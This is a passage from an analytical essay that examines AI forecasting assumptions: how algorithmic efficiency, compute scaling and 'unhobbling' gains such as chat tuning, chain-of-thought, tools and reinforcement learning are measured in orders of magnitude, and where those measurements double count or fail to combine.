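How much progress is credited to algorithms also depends on the level of performance a researcher chooses as the target. Erdil and Besiroglu showed that algorithms look unimportant if the target is easy, because old designs soon reach it with extra compute, but seem to explain nearly all progress if it is hard. They calculated that this choice alone could change Hernandez and Brown's estimate of the pace of algorithmic progress about tenfold.

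Different starting points may also explain why studies divide the credit between compute and algorithms so differently. Ho and colleagues, whose data go back to the LSTM era, attribute roughly 40% of the growth in effective compute to algorithms. *Is there “Secret Sauce” in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analysed 809 models released between 2022 and 2025 and found that training compute explained 80 to 90% of the differences in performance at the frontier. Nearly all of those models are transformers, so the analysis counts their steeper slope as part of the return to compute. Ho and colleagues also measure progress over time, whereas Mertens and colleagues measure differences between models, so the two results may not contradict each other.

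For a forecaster who extends both trends, the split doesn't matter as long as compute keeps growing at its old rate. It matters when that rate changes. Suppose compute has grown by 0.5 OOMs a year and measured efficiency by another 0.5. If A grows as C^0.2, scaling supplied 0.1 of the efficiency gain and new ideas supplied 0.4. With an exponent of 0.39, which follows from the current revision's slopes for LSTMs and transformers, scaling supplied about 0.2 and new ideas 0.3. The table shows how fast effective compute would then grow if new ideas kept coming at the same rate:

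| Future compute growth (OOMs a year) | Simple sum | A grows as C^0.2 | A grows as C^0.39 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The simple sum is exactly right in the second row for any exponent. It is too high if compute growth slows and too low if it speeds up. The errors are fairly small over a year or two but accumulate over a decade.

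Forethought made a similar calculation from the first version of the experiments. Between 2017 and 2025, algorithmic efficiency grew 21,400-fold for a developer who kept up with the growth in compute, but only 155-fold for one whose training runs stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. That is 4.3 OOMs compared with 2.2, so about half of the measured progress in OOMs came from scaling up. Almost all of the 155-fold gain came from the switch to transformers.

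This problem does little to weaken Aschenbrenner's forecast up to 2027, because labs have been adding compute at roughly the rate he assumed. It matters more for his argument about the 2030s. If some of the efficiency gain depends on larger training runs, progress will slow more sharply after the build-out than he suggests. That would strengthen his case that AGI either arrives during the rapid growth or may take much longer.

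### Does measuring more often remove the problem?

The distinction between efficiency gains and gains from scaling matters most for the idea of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do AI research and each improvement speeds up the next. The number of chips doesn't grow in this scenario, so all the progress has to come from efficiency. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) simulated this many times with different assumptions. An explosion occurred in 49% of the simulations overall, in none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. A forecaster who counts gains from scaling as algorithmic progress will therefore overestimate the chance of an explosion.

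Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that this bias exists but thinks it is small. His argument depends on how labs measure their progress. In his hypothetical example, a lab trains its best model of 2025 with 10²⁵ FLOP and its best model of 2026 with 3 × 10²⁵, then calculates that its 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model. Dividing 10²⁶ by 3 × 10²⁵ gives an efficiency gain of about 3.3. Davidson guesses that rumours of tenfold yearly gains come from calculations like this.

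To find out how much it would have gained without more compute, the lab should test the 2026 methods at the 2025 scale of 10²⁵ FLOP. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match the resulting model, the gain is only a factor of 2.5. The uncorrected figure is too high by 0.12 OOMs, which is small compared with the uncertainty in published estimates.

The bias is small because the lab compares each model with its recent predecessor. Both models are transformers, so the transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM doesn't affect the comparison. Only the methods introduced during the past year benefit from that year's growth in compute, which is small. Over a longer period the effect could be large. In another of Davidson's invented examples, mixture-of-experts is worth a factor of 1.1 when researchers discover it and a factor of 4 after training runs have grown a thousandfold.

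Frequent measurement also changes what the total means. Suppose a lab adopts a method that is 10 times as efficient as the old one, and this advantage then grows with compute, C, as C^0.2 while the lab increases its compute 1,000-fold. Adding up yearly comparisons gives 1 + 3 = 4 OOMs of growth in effective compute. Comparing with the original method throughout gives 4.6, because the advantage has grown by another factor of 4, or about 0.6 OOMs. A forecaster can use either unit but shouldn't mix them, for instance by measuring a past jump in one and the future rate of progress in the other.

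Davidson's argument seems right for labs that measure in this way, but he is guessing that they do, and he asks them to publish figures that would show it. His argument also doesn't cover the estimates behind Aschenbrenner's rate of 0.5 OOMs a year, which come from studies spanning about a decade. Frequent measurement also can't show whether researchers would have found the next improvement without larger training runs. Forethought argues that more compute makes good methods easier to recognise, because even a badly built transformer would easily beat an LSTM at today's scale. Researchers might make fewer discoveries if compute stayed fixed.

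### Counting one gain twice

A separate problem is counting the same improvement under both compute and algorithms. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, suspects that this inflates Dario Amodei's estimate of a fourfold efficiency gain each year. That rate would compound to a more than 16,000-fold gain over seven years, and Byrnes can't find enough known improvements to explain even a 3,000-fold gain.

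The first of his two examples concerns utilisation, the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves. A lab runs its chips at 60% of their peak, then buys more chips. The connections between them become a bottleneck, and utilisation falls to 40%. The engineers then rewrite the software and bring utilisation back to 60%. Someone at the lab might reasonably call this a 1.5-fold efficiency gain.

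Suppose the lab doubled its number of chips. With utilisation back at 60%, its training compute has also doubled. A forecaster who then credits algorithms with a further factor of 1.5 gets total growth of 3 times, which is 0.18 OOMs too high. The forecaster could consistently credit the new chips with a factor of 1.33 and the engineers with 1.5, since these multiply to 2, but a count of FLOP already includes both.

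In Byrnes's other example, a lab cuts its costs by a factor of 1.3 by training with less precise numbers, which new chips can often process faster. Engineers have to adapt the training method so that the model doesn't get worse, and the lab records the saving as algorithmic progress. But an outsider who estimates training compute from the chips' low-precision speed has already counted that saving. The speculative estimate of 10²⁷ FLOP for Claude Mythos uses 8-bit speeds, so also counting the switch from 16-bit arithmetic as algorithmic progress would count the same gain twice.

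Improvements of this kind also run out, because utilisation can't exceed 100%. A lab that already achieves 60% can gain at most another factor of 1.67, or 0.22 OOMs. Engineers may have to work hard just to keep utilisation from falling as clusters grow, but that work can't produce a steady exponential gain in efficiency.

Byrnes admits that he has no experience of training language models, and he is guessing at what Amodei counted. His suspicion is still reasonable, because the improvements Amodei had in mind included better ways of running a model on the underlying hardware. The suspicion applies much less to Aschenbrenner's main estimate. Ho and colleagues used numbers of parameters and training tokens, which determine how much arithmetic a run needs but not how quickly the chips perform it, so their efficiency gain doesn't include better utilisation.

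### Falling prices are a poor proxy

Measurements in dollars are especially prone to double counting, because a price combines the amount of arithmetic with the cost of doing it. Andrej Karpathy's small model nanochat matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and cost about $73 to train, compared with roughly $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier. Byrnes guesses that this 600-fold fall came from cheaper hardware (a factor of 6), better data (8), better learning algorithms (5) and better use of the hardware (2.5). On those figures, only the gains from data and learning algorithms, a factor of 40 together, clearly belong in A. A forecaster who counted the full 600 in A would overstate algorithmic progress by 1.2 OOMs.

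Aschenbrenner's evidence from prices is about the cost of running models, which can fall without any gain in training efficiency. For example, halving a model's parameters and doubling its training text leaves the training compute unchanged but roughly halves the cost of producing each token.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) tries to isolate the part of the price fall that comes from better algorithms. It uses only open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so competition keeps profit margins low. It then divides the fall in price by the fall in hardware costs, which leaves a factor of about 3 a year.

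This matches Ho and colleagues' estimate for training, but the agreement doesn't confirm either figure. Byrnes thinks the price trend mostly reflects distillation from ever better large models, which doesn't make the large models cheaper to train. Situational Awareness argues that many improvements help with both training and use, for example by reducing the number of parameters a model needs. Some improvements do help with both, but prices alone aren't enough to identify which ones.

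### Individual improvements overlap

Forecasters sometimes estimate the efficiency term by multiplying the separate gains from known improvements. Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that this overestimates the total. When they replaced four modern components of a transformer one at a time, the efficiency losses multiplied to a factor of 3.55, but replacing all four together lost only a factor of 1.33. For the whole set of changes from an LSTM to a modern transformer, the separate gains multiplied to a factor of 21.7, but the measured gain was 7.9 in the paper's current revision, a difference of 0.44 OOMs.

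They explain this by comparing it to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine would probably perform worse than it did in the Model T, because the other parts aren't designed for it. Replacing one part at a time therefore exaggerates how much each contributes. The size of the overlap is uncertain, since the joint gain from the four components is 2.7 when estimated from individual training runs instead of fitted curves.

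The public evidence that Aschenbrenner cites implies an 18-fold gain, with a factor of 6 from a package of small changes multiplied by 3 from Chinchilla. The package resembles the one that Gundlach and colleagues tested. If it contributed a factor of only 1.33 to 2.7, the total gain falls to a factor of 4 to 8, or 0.6 to 0.9 OOMs, just below his range of 1 to 2 OOMs. Mixture-of-experts and better data could make up the difference. Overlap between techniques does not bias studies like that of Ho and colleagues, which estimate the total gain without adding up its parts. Techniques used after pretraining can overlap too.

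### How to combine the ranges

Aschenbrenner's total of 3 to 6 OOMs adds 2 to 3 from compute to 1 to 3 from algorithms. That range is right only if both terms turn out low together or high together. If they are independent, a low value for one will often be offset by a high value for the other, so the range for the total should be narrower.

Suppose the two ranges cover the same probability, say 80% each, and the errors follow a bell curve. Let w be half the width of a range, so that w is 0.5 for compute and 1 for algorithms. The half-width of the total follows from

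w² = 0.5² + 1² + 2 × ρ × 0.5 × 1 = 1.25 + ρ

where ρ is the correlation between the two errors, from −1 when they always offset each other to 1 when they always move together. The midpoint is 2.5 + 2 = 4.5 OOMs in every case:

| Correlation (ρ) | 80% range for the total (OOMs) |
|---|---|
| −0.5 | 3.6 to 5.4 |
| 0 | 3.4 to 5.6 |
| 0.5 | 3.2 to 5.8 |
| 1 | 3.0 to 6.0 |

The total has a 20% chance of falling outside 3 to 6 orders of magnitude if the terms are perfectly correlated, and about a 9% chance if they are independent. Aschenbrenner doesn't say how much probability his ranges cover, so these percentages only illustrate the effect of correlation.

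Future growth in compute and in algorithmic efficiency is probably positively correlated. The same investors pay for chips and researchers, so both budgets would shrink if they lost confidence. A shortage of chips would hold back experiments as well as training runs. Scale-dependent algorithms add to the correlation, because a lab with less compute also gets less out of the methods it already has. If algorithmic efficiency grows as compute to the power of 0.2, a shortfall of 1 OOM in compute lowers the total by 1.2 OOMs.

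Some effects work in the opposite direction. A lab that can't buy enough chips has more reason to look for savings, and OpenAI put more post-training into a smaller model for GPT-5 partly for this reason. Labs also run small experiments to see how good their methods are before deciding how much compute to use, as Parker Whitfill explains in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025). A promising result might persuade a lab to pay for a bigger run, or let it reach its target with a smaller one. On balance, a correlation of around 0.5 seems reasonable, which would make Aschenbrenner's 3 to 6 only slightly too wide.

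Errors in measuring past growth in compute and algorithmic efficiency tend to cancel. Suppose an outsider estimates that a model took twice as much compute as it did. The compute entry is 0.3 orders of magnitude too high, but the model also looks half as efficient as it is, so the algorithm entry is 0.3 too low and the total is unchanged. This is one reason a historical total can be more reliable than either of its parts.

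## Can gains from chat tuning, tools and reasoning be measured in orders of magnitude?

Researchers can measure such gains in OOMs, but only for one technique on one test at a time. A forecaster who wanted to add unhobbling to the formula for effective compute would write

E = C × A × U

where U is the gain from unhobbling. This needs one value of U for the whole model, and the measurements don't give one. The same technique can be worth 2 OOMs on one test and nothing on another, and two techniques together are often worth much less than their separate gains suggest.

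### How compute-equivalent gain works

The usual method comes from Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. It has four steps:

1. Measure the score of a model trained with compute C, without the technique.
2. Measure the score of a model trained with the same compute, with the technique.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model without the technique would need to reach the higher score.
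4. Divide C′ by C to get the compute-equivalent gain.

Suppose a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP scores 40% on a maths test, and each doubling of training compute adds 5 points. Its developers teach it to use a calculator, and it now scores 50%. Without the calculator, a model would need two doublings, or 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, to score as well. The gain is equivalent to a factor of 4 in training compute, or 0.6 OOMs. On a test of recalling capital cities, the model scores 60% with or without the calculator, so the gain on that test is a factor of 1, or 0 OOMs.

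Averaging the two results gives 0.3 OOMs, which is wrong for both tests. Adding a second maths test would raise the average to 0.4 without any change in the model.

The result also depends on how much pretraining helps. If each doubling of pretraining compute added only 2 points to the maths score, the same 10-point improvement would take five doublings, and the calculator's compute-equivalent gain would be a factor of 32. A large gain can therefore mean that the technique helps a lot or that extra pretraining helps little.

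### Five kinds of technique

Davidson and colleagues sorted techniques into tools, prompting, scaffolding, ways of choosing among several solutions, and better data for fine-tuning (further training on a small, specialised dataset). Here is one example of each:

| Technique | Kind | Compute-equivalent gain | One-off cost (share of training compute) | Cost of each use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer, which uses a calculator, search engine and other tools | tools | over 20x on maths and facts, none on translation | 0.1% | unchanged |
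| Solved examples in the prompt | prompting | over 26x on one set of language tests, about 2x on others | none | 5x to 50x |
| LATS, an agent that searches through possible actions | scaffolding | over 10x on programming | none | 80x |
| A second model that picks the best of 100 answers | choosing solutions | over 26x on maths | 0.05% | 200x |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | data | about 5x on easier tests, over 67x on harder ones | 10% | unchanged |

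Most of the techniques in the survey gave gains equivalent to using more than 5 times the training compute, and many were equivalent to more than 20 times. Aschenbrenner gives the typical range as 5 to 30 times, or 0.7 to 1.5 OOMs. The one-off process of teaching a model to use a technique usually took less than 1% of the model's original training compute.

The survey used only published results, looking for cases where a small model with a technique beat a larger model without it. For example, Toolformer beat GPT-3 on maths although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much training compute, so the gain was more than 20-fold. If several pairs of models qualified, the survey usually kept the one that gave the highest figure. It also warns that researchers tend to publish the tests on which their own technique does best.

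Where they had enough data, they fitted a scaling curve instead, and some of the results are hard to believe. The estimated gain from combining fine-tuning on scientific text with taking the most common of many answers was a factor of 1.2 million on the MATH benchmark and a factor of 6 on GSM8K, an easier maths test. They conclude that their simple curve probably doesn't describe how MATH scores rise with compute.

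### Human preference: over 100 times

The largest equivalent that Aschenbrenner quotes comes from Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They tuned GPT-3 in two stages, first on example answers and then on human raters' preferences. The raters preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, to GPT-3 even when InstructGPT had 1.3 billion parameters and GPT-3 had 175 billion. OpenAI had trained every size of GPT-3 on the same amount of text, so training the larger model had taken about 135 times as much compute, a difference of 2.1 OOMs.

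The raters judged answers to requests from OpenAI's customers, mostly for writing or ideas. A bigger base model continues the text of a request more fluently but still doesn't do what the customer asked. The factor of over 100 therefore shows mainly that pretraining is a poor way to teach a model to follow instructions.

The same tuning gives very different results on other measures. Davidson and colleagues multiply the gains from its two stages to get a factor of over 3,900 for following instructions, but they find little or no gain on many standard language tests. Ouyang and colleagues report that tuning made the model worse at some reading-comprehension and translation tests, though mixing in some ordinary pretraining reduced these losses.

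On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, Davidson and colleagues credit InstructGPT with a gain of over 130 because its 1.3-billion-parameter version beat the largest GPT-3. But Ouyang and colleagues found that their main model of that size did slightly worse than an untuned GPT-3 of the same size. If both comparisons are right, the small model scored higher because GPT-3 became less truthful as it grew, and tuning contributed nothing.

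### Written-out reasoning: over 10 times

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, put eight maths problems with worked solutions into the prompt, so that the model would write out its own steps before answering. This more than doubled the scores of the largest models in OpenAI's GPT and Google's PaLM families on the GSM8K maths benchmark. On problems that need only one step, it raised scores very little or lowered them. It did not help models much smaller than about 100 billion parameters, which wrote fluent but illogical steps.

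The researchers also tested whether the model just benefits from more computation. When they had it print a row of dots in place of the reasoning, it scored about the same as it had without any reasoning. Writing the steps after the answer didn't help either. So extra test-time compute isn't enough by itself, and the model has to put something useful in the extra tokens.

Wei and colleagues didn't convert their results into training compute, but Davidson and colleagues did. PaLM with 62 billion parameters outscored the 540-billion-parameter version when only the smaller model wrote out its steps, so they put the gain at about 9 times the training compute. That is probably too high, because Google had trained the largest PaLM on too little text for its size, and the extra compute improved it less than it should have. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the calculation with newer models from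 Anthropic, the gain was between 1.2 and 2 times on seven tests, most of them less mathematical. On the eighth, a set of algebra problems, the larger model did worse than the smaller one, so the method gave no meaningful answer.

### METR's agent tasks: 5% to nearly 40%

Aschenbrenner's figures for agents built on GPT-4 come from a METR report (2024) that covers 195 fairly easy tasks, such as building a small website, repairing a server and answering research questions. The base model succeeded on 5% of them (±2 points). The version OpenAI released in June 2023 reached 30% with the same simple scaffolding. METR then raised the rate to 38% by adding better tools and a second model that chose among eight possible actions at every step.

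OpenAI's post-training produced most of the gain. METR put a good deal of work into its own improvements, but they added only 8 points, which was not statistically significant. The figure for the base model may be too low, because METR spent only a day or two finding a good prompt for it. METR included some kinds of task only after checking that a GPT-4 agent could sometimes complete them, which probably exaggerates the differences between agents.

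METR had no larger base model to compare with, so none of these percentages is a compute equivalent. But it found that OpenAI's post-training helped about as much as switching its best agent from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Davidson and colleagues guess that GPT-4 took about 10 times as much training compute as GPT-3.5, which would make the post-training worth roughly 1 OOM on these tasks. This estimate is rough because the two models also differed in other ways.

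### From Hex to 3 OOMs of pretraining

The remaining estimate, that 4 OOMs of test-time compute are equivalent to 3 OOMs of pretraining compute, is a projection. Aschenbrenner takes the ratio from *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021).

In the board game Hex, two players take turns placing pieces, and each tries to connect opposite sides of the board. Jones trained about 200 neural networks to play it through games against themselves. Before each move, the network guides a search through possible continuations. A larger search uses more test-time compute and usually finds a better move. On a 9-by-9 board, Jones found that a network trained with 10 times as much compute could play equally well with about a fifteenth as much test-time compute.

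A factor of 15 is 1.2 OOMs, so each OOM of training replaces 1.2 OOMs of test-time compute. Dividing 4 by 1.2 gives 3.3, which Situational Awareness rounds down to 3.

Jones varied the search from 1 position to 512, a range of only 2.7 OOMs, so the projection goes well beyond the data even for Hex. Each network also stopped improving once its search was large enough. Hex has fixed rules and a definite winner, so a search program can avoid illegal moves and keep track of the game. A language model that reasons for a million tokens lacks these safeguards, and an early mistake can spoil everything after it. Aschenbrenner's claim is conditional on a similar relationship holding for language models.

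### Why the gains don't add up

Aschenbrenner doesn't add up the gains from unhobbling, and it would be a mistake to do so. A factor of over 100 is more than 2 OOMs, and a factor of over 10 is more than 1. With 3 more from test-time compute, the total would be over 6 OOMs, which is more than the top of his range for compute and algorithms combined.

The gains belong to different periods. Chat tuning and written-out reasoning both date from 2022 or earlier, and GPT-4 already benefited from them when it was released. Only the 3 OOMs from longer reasoning fall within the forecast period.

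Written-out reasoning is also a form of test-time compute. Davidson and colleagues estimate that it makes answers up to 10 times as long. At the exchange rate from Hex, 10 times as much test-time compute would be worth about 7 times as much training compute. This is close to the factor of 9 that Davidson and colleagues found for PaLM. The two figures seem to be measurements of the same effect at different lengths of reasoning.

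The gains are also measured on different tests. Suppose the calculator from the earlier example improves only maths, by a factor of 4, and a search engine improves only recall, also by a factor of 4. Multiplying the two gives 16, or 1.2 OOMs, but a model with both tools gains only a factor of 4 on each test. Similarly, a gain of 2 OOMs in human preference and a gain of 1 OOM in maths can't be added to get 3 OOMs.

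Even gains on a single subject can't simply be multiplied. Davidson and colleagues list four techniques that improve maths performance as much as multiplying training compute by about 20 (tools), 9 (written-out steps), 26 (a second model that checks answers) and 8 (better training for the checker). The product of these factors is about 37,000, or 4.6 OOMs. Toolformer's base model, a 6-billion-parameter model from 2021, took 1.5 × 10²² FLOP to train. If the gains multiplied, the four techniques would make this small model as good at maths as a plain model trained with 5.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP (slightly more than Grok 4 used), which is implausible.

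Davidson and colleagues also suspect that the combined gain is much lower than the product of the individual gains, but they found few studies that tested techniques both separately and together. *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, a follow-up for the risk-assessment organisation SaferAI, made only very rough estimates of how fast these gains grow over time. It listed how techniques combine as one of the main questions for experiments to settle.

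### Gains that pretraining can't match

Some techniques let a model do things that no amount of pretraining would. A model without internet access can't look up this morning's share prices, however large it is. Davidson and colleagues mention an agent that planned chemical syntheses and ran them on laboratory robots. A language model alone can't operate a robot, however much compute it is trained with, so the gain has no finite value when measured as extra training compute. The gain also has no finite value if scores without the technique level off at 80% and the technique raises them to 90%.

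Measuring gains in orders of magnitude works worst for scaffolding and computer use. This is a problem for the forecast because these are probably the most important parts of the change Aschenbrenner cares about most, from a chatbot to an agent that can use a computer.

Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, lists chat tuning and reinforcement learning among the changes that can't really be measured as efficiency. A small model with this training often matches a larger one without it, which gives a valid ratio for a particular benchmark, but the formula needs a ratio for the model as a whole.

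### Gains that later models absorb

Prompting a model to write out its steps helps if it would otherwise answer at once. If developers train the next model to write out its steps by default, the same prompt adds almost nothing. The new model's higher score already includes the gain from writing out steps, so a forecaster who adds the old gain from the prompt to that score counts it twice.

METR's results suggest that something similar happened with agents. Once OpenAI had tuned GPT-4 well, elaborate scaffolding added little, and two publicly available agent programs did noticeably worse than METR's simplest one. METR took this as tentative evidence that a well-tuned model is hard to improve dramatically through scaffolding alone, though it still expected substantial room for improvement.

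Gains can also grow with model size. Written-out reasoning helped only large models, and the smaller versions of Toolformer did not learn to use their tools well. A compute-equivalent gain measured on one generation of models may therefore be too high or too low for the next.

### Paying at every use

A developer pays for training compute once but for test-time compute every time someone uses the model. Suppose training takes C units of compute, and answering all the questions users ever ask would take I units without written-out reasoning. If reasoning makes answers 10 times as long, it adds 9I units.

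The alternative is to train a model with 9 times the compute, which costs an extra 8C. Under the Chinchilla rule that model has 3 times as many parameters, so answering costs an extra 2I. The two options cost the same when

9I = 8C + 2I

or when I is about 1.1 times C. Reasoning is cheaper for a model with few users, and the larger training run is cheaper for a popular one. For the technique that picks the best of 100 answers, which is worth a factor of 26 and costs 200 times as much per use, the balance tips when I is only 13% of C.

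Very long reasoning adds much more compute per answer. The hypothetical 100-billion-parameter model described earlier would use 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to write a million tokens, so three million answers of that length would take as much compute as its whole training run. At a thousand tokens each, it would take three billion answers to use that much. An OOM of test-time compute improves only the answers it is used on, unlike an OOM of training compute, which improves every answer the model gives.

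### Reasoning models in 2025

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025) gives the best recent estimate. It compares o1, the first model OpenAI trained specifically to reason at length, with GPT-4o, its likely predecessor. Epoch AI fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores of OpenAI's non-reasoning models and used it to estimate how much pretraining compute such a model would have needed to match o1. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the gain was equivalent to using about 9 times as much pretraining compute.

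The central estimate was about 10, with a range from 1 to 100, across several pairs of models from OpenAI and Anthropic and three maths and science tests. Epoch AI thinks reasoning models probably took less than 20% more training compute than their ordinary counterparts. It also compared the scores of such pairs on a wider set of benchmarks and found practically no improvement on about 10% of them, including guessing where a photograph was taken. OpenAI reportedly saw little improvement in personal writing either.

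Epoch AI stresses how uncertain these figures are. It had to guess which models were related, and it didn't separate out better pretraining methods, which may have made the estimated gain too low. It also warns that a very large equivalent may describe a pretraining run that couldn't be done, because there isn't enough text for it.

The most useful result for assessing Aschenbrenner's projection comes from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can answer with or without extended reasoning. Epoch AI found that reasoning training and longer reasoning contributed about equally to the model's gain. If the total gain is equivalent to 10 times as much pretraining compute, each contributed a factor of about 3, or half an OOM. Claude used 10 to 20 times as many tokens when reasoning at length, so 1 to 1.3 OOMs of test-time compute would have had the effect of only half an OOM of pretraining compute.

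This table compares that rate with others and shows what 4 OOMs of test-time compute would be worth if each rate held over that whole range. AlphaCode is a DeepMind programming system that writes many candidate programs and picks the best.

| Evidence | Extra test-time compute | Equivalent in training | Value of 4 OOMs of test-time compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hex | 15x | 10x | 3.3 OOMs |
| AlphaCode, with more candidate programs | 1,000x | over 100x | at least 2.7 OOMs |
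| Choosing the best of 100 maths answers | 200x | over 26x | at least 2.5 OOMs |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10x to 20x | about 3x | 1.5 to 2 OOMs |

Aschenbrenner's figure of 3 OOMs is not absurd, but the only row about long reasoning by a general-purpose model implies about half that. That row is also the least certain, and none of the evidence covers the full 4 OOMs.

Estimates of overall progress usually leave out test-time compute. Scher's estimates of 16- to 60-fold a year, in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, include gains from post-training but count only training compute. By this measure, a newer model that matches an older one with a tenth of the training compute is a tenfold improvement, even if it uses 20 times as many tokens per answer. One person replying in the comments concedes that this trade-off might make it improper to compare models with low and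 high test-time compute.

### Does the gain depend on pretraining?

A single value of U would also have to stay the same as pretraining grows. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this with chess in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. They pretrained small language models on records of human games, fine-tuned them on written-out lines of play, and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. Each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raised the share of puzzles solved by a fixed amount, at least until the models approached their limit. But that amount grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens.

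So reinforcement learning and pretraining strengthen each other, and a gain measured on a weak base model would underestimate the gain on a strong one. Shen and colleagues found the same pattern in a billion-parameter model trained on mathematical text. Their models are tiny by commercial standards and are trained in a single skill, so the exact relationship may not carry over to leading models.

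The best share of compute to give reinforcement learning also changed, rising from 5% to 32% for a model with 20 million parameters as the total compute budget grew. The small one-off amounts of compute in the 2023 survey are therefore a poor guide to reasoning models. If a developer uses as much compute for reasoning training as for pretraining, and the result matches a model with 10 times the pretraining compute, the gain per unit of training compute is a factor of 5. A forecaster who has already counted the extra training in C should use 5 for U, since using 10 would count the reasoning training twice.

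## Does unhobbling release ability a model already has?

The word "unhobbling" implies that something stops a model from using an ability it already has. This describes some of the changes on Aschenbrenner's list well, but it only partly fits reinforcement learning, the most important of them since 2024. In experiments, reinforcement learning mostly makes a model reliable at things it could already do occasionally, but it can also teach it procedures that the base model practically never produces.

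### A mixed category

The changes on the list all make a base model more useful, but they have little else in common:

| Change | Alters the parameters? | Needs large training compute? | Raises the cost of each use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat tuning | yes | no | no |
| Prompting for written-out steps | no | no | yes, through longer answers |
| Scaffolding | no | no | yes, often many times over |
| Tools | sometimes | no | varies |
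| Longer context | usually | some | yes, when the context is full |
| Memory as saved notes | no | no | yes, because the model rereads them |
| Memory as learning on the job | yes | unknown | unknown |
| Reinforcement learning on reasoning and agent tasks | yes | yes, by 2025 | yes, through longer answers |

It is easy to argue that an ability was latent if the model's parameters stay the same. Situational Awareness cites results on SWE-bench, a test made of real software problems. GPT-4 solved about 2% of the problems by itself and 14 to 23% when the scaffolding of a coding agent called Devin organised the work, though the same model still wrote the code.

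Tools and longer context also give a model outside information. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro used a dictionary and a grammar in its prompt to learn a language that was not on the internet. It could already use a grammar book, but it got the vocabulary from the prompt.

Training that changes the parameters is harder to judge, because it could uncover an ability or create one. Later rounds of post-training raised GPT-4's score on the MATH benchmark from about 50% to 72%. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, attributed this to latent abilities, but it is impossible to tell from the scores alone whether he was right.

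### Why reinforcement learning might only elicit

In the usual method for mathematics, the model writes several answers to each problem, and a program marks each answer 1 if the final result is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then makes the better answers more probable and the worse ones less probable. GRPO, a widely used version, gives each answer the weight

A = (r − m) / s

where r is the answer's mark, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the marks for that problem. If two of eight answers are right, m is 0.25 and s is about 0.43, so each right answer gets a weight of +1.7 and each wrong one −0.6.

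If all eight answers are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 tries has less than a 1% chance of getting at least one of eight answers right. Reinforcement learning therefore works mainly on problems that the model already solves sometimes.

### Counting what a model can do in many tries

To test whether an ability is latent, researchers give the base model many tries. *Pass@k* is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k tries. If its chance of solving a problem is p on each try, then for that problem

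pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds 1% of the time has a pass@256 of 92%. In practice researchers draw n answers, count the number c that are right, and calculate the chance that a random k of them include a right one:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a.

Pass@1 and pass@k can rank models in opposite orders. Suppose one model solves every problem 10% of the time, while another always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. The second model has the higher pass@1, 50% compared with 10%, but with 256 tries at each problem, the first solves practically all of them and the second still solves half.

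Lucky guesses can inflate the measure. Answers on the AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right answer about 23% of the time.

### Base models catch up

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known experiments, which compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning. The trained versions did better when each model had one or a few tries at a problem. With tens or hundreds of tries, the base models caught up and usually overtook them on mathematics, programming and problems with images.

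In one experiment they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics and tested it along the way:

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

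Training quadrupled the model's success rate on single tries at the training problems but slightly reduced the share of problems it could solve at all. On the 30 AIME problems from 2024, a trained model solved 19 within the allowed tries, and its base model solved the same 19 plus four more.

Guessing doesn't seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the base model's right answers to 25 very hard problems from the GSM8K maths test and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. The results in programming were similar, and a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

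If reinforcement learning only elicits ability the base model already has, its gains have a ceiling. The model in the table could in principle rise from 42.5% to about 67% on single tries at the training problems, but a forecaster who extended the earlier rise beyond that would be wrong. Raising the ceiling would take a better base model or distillation from a stronger model. Distillation did expand what a model could solve in these experiments.

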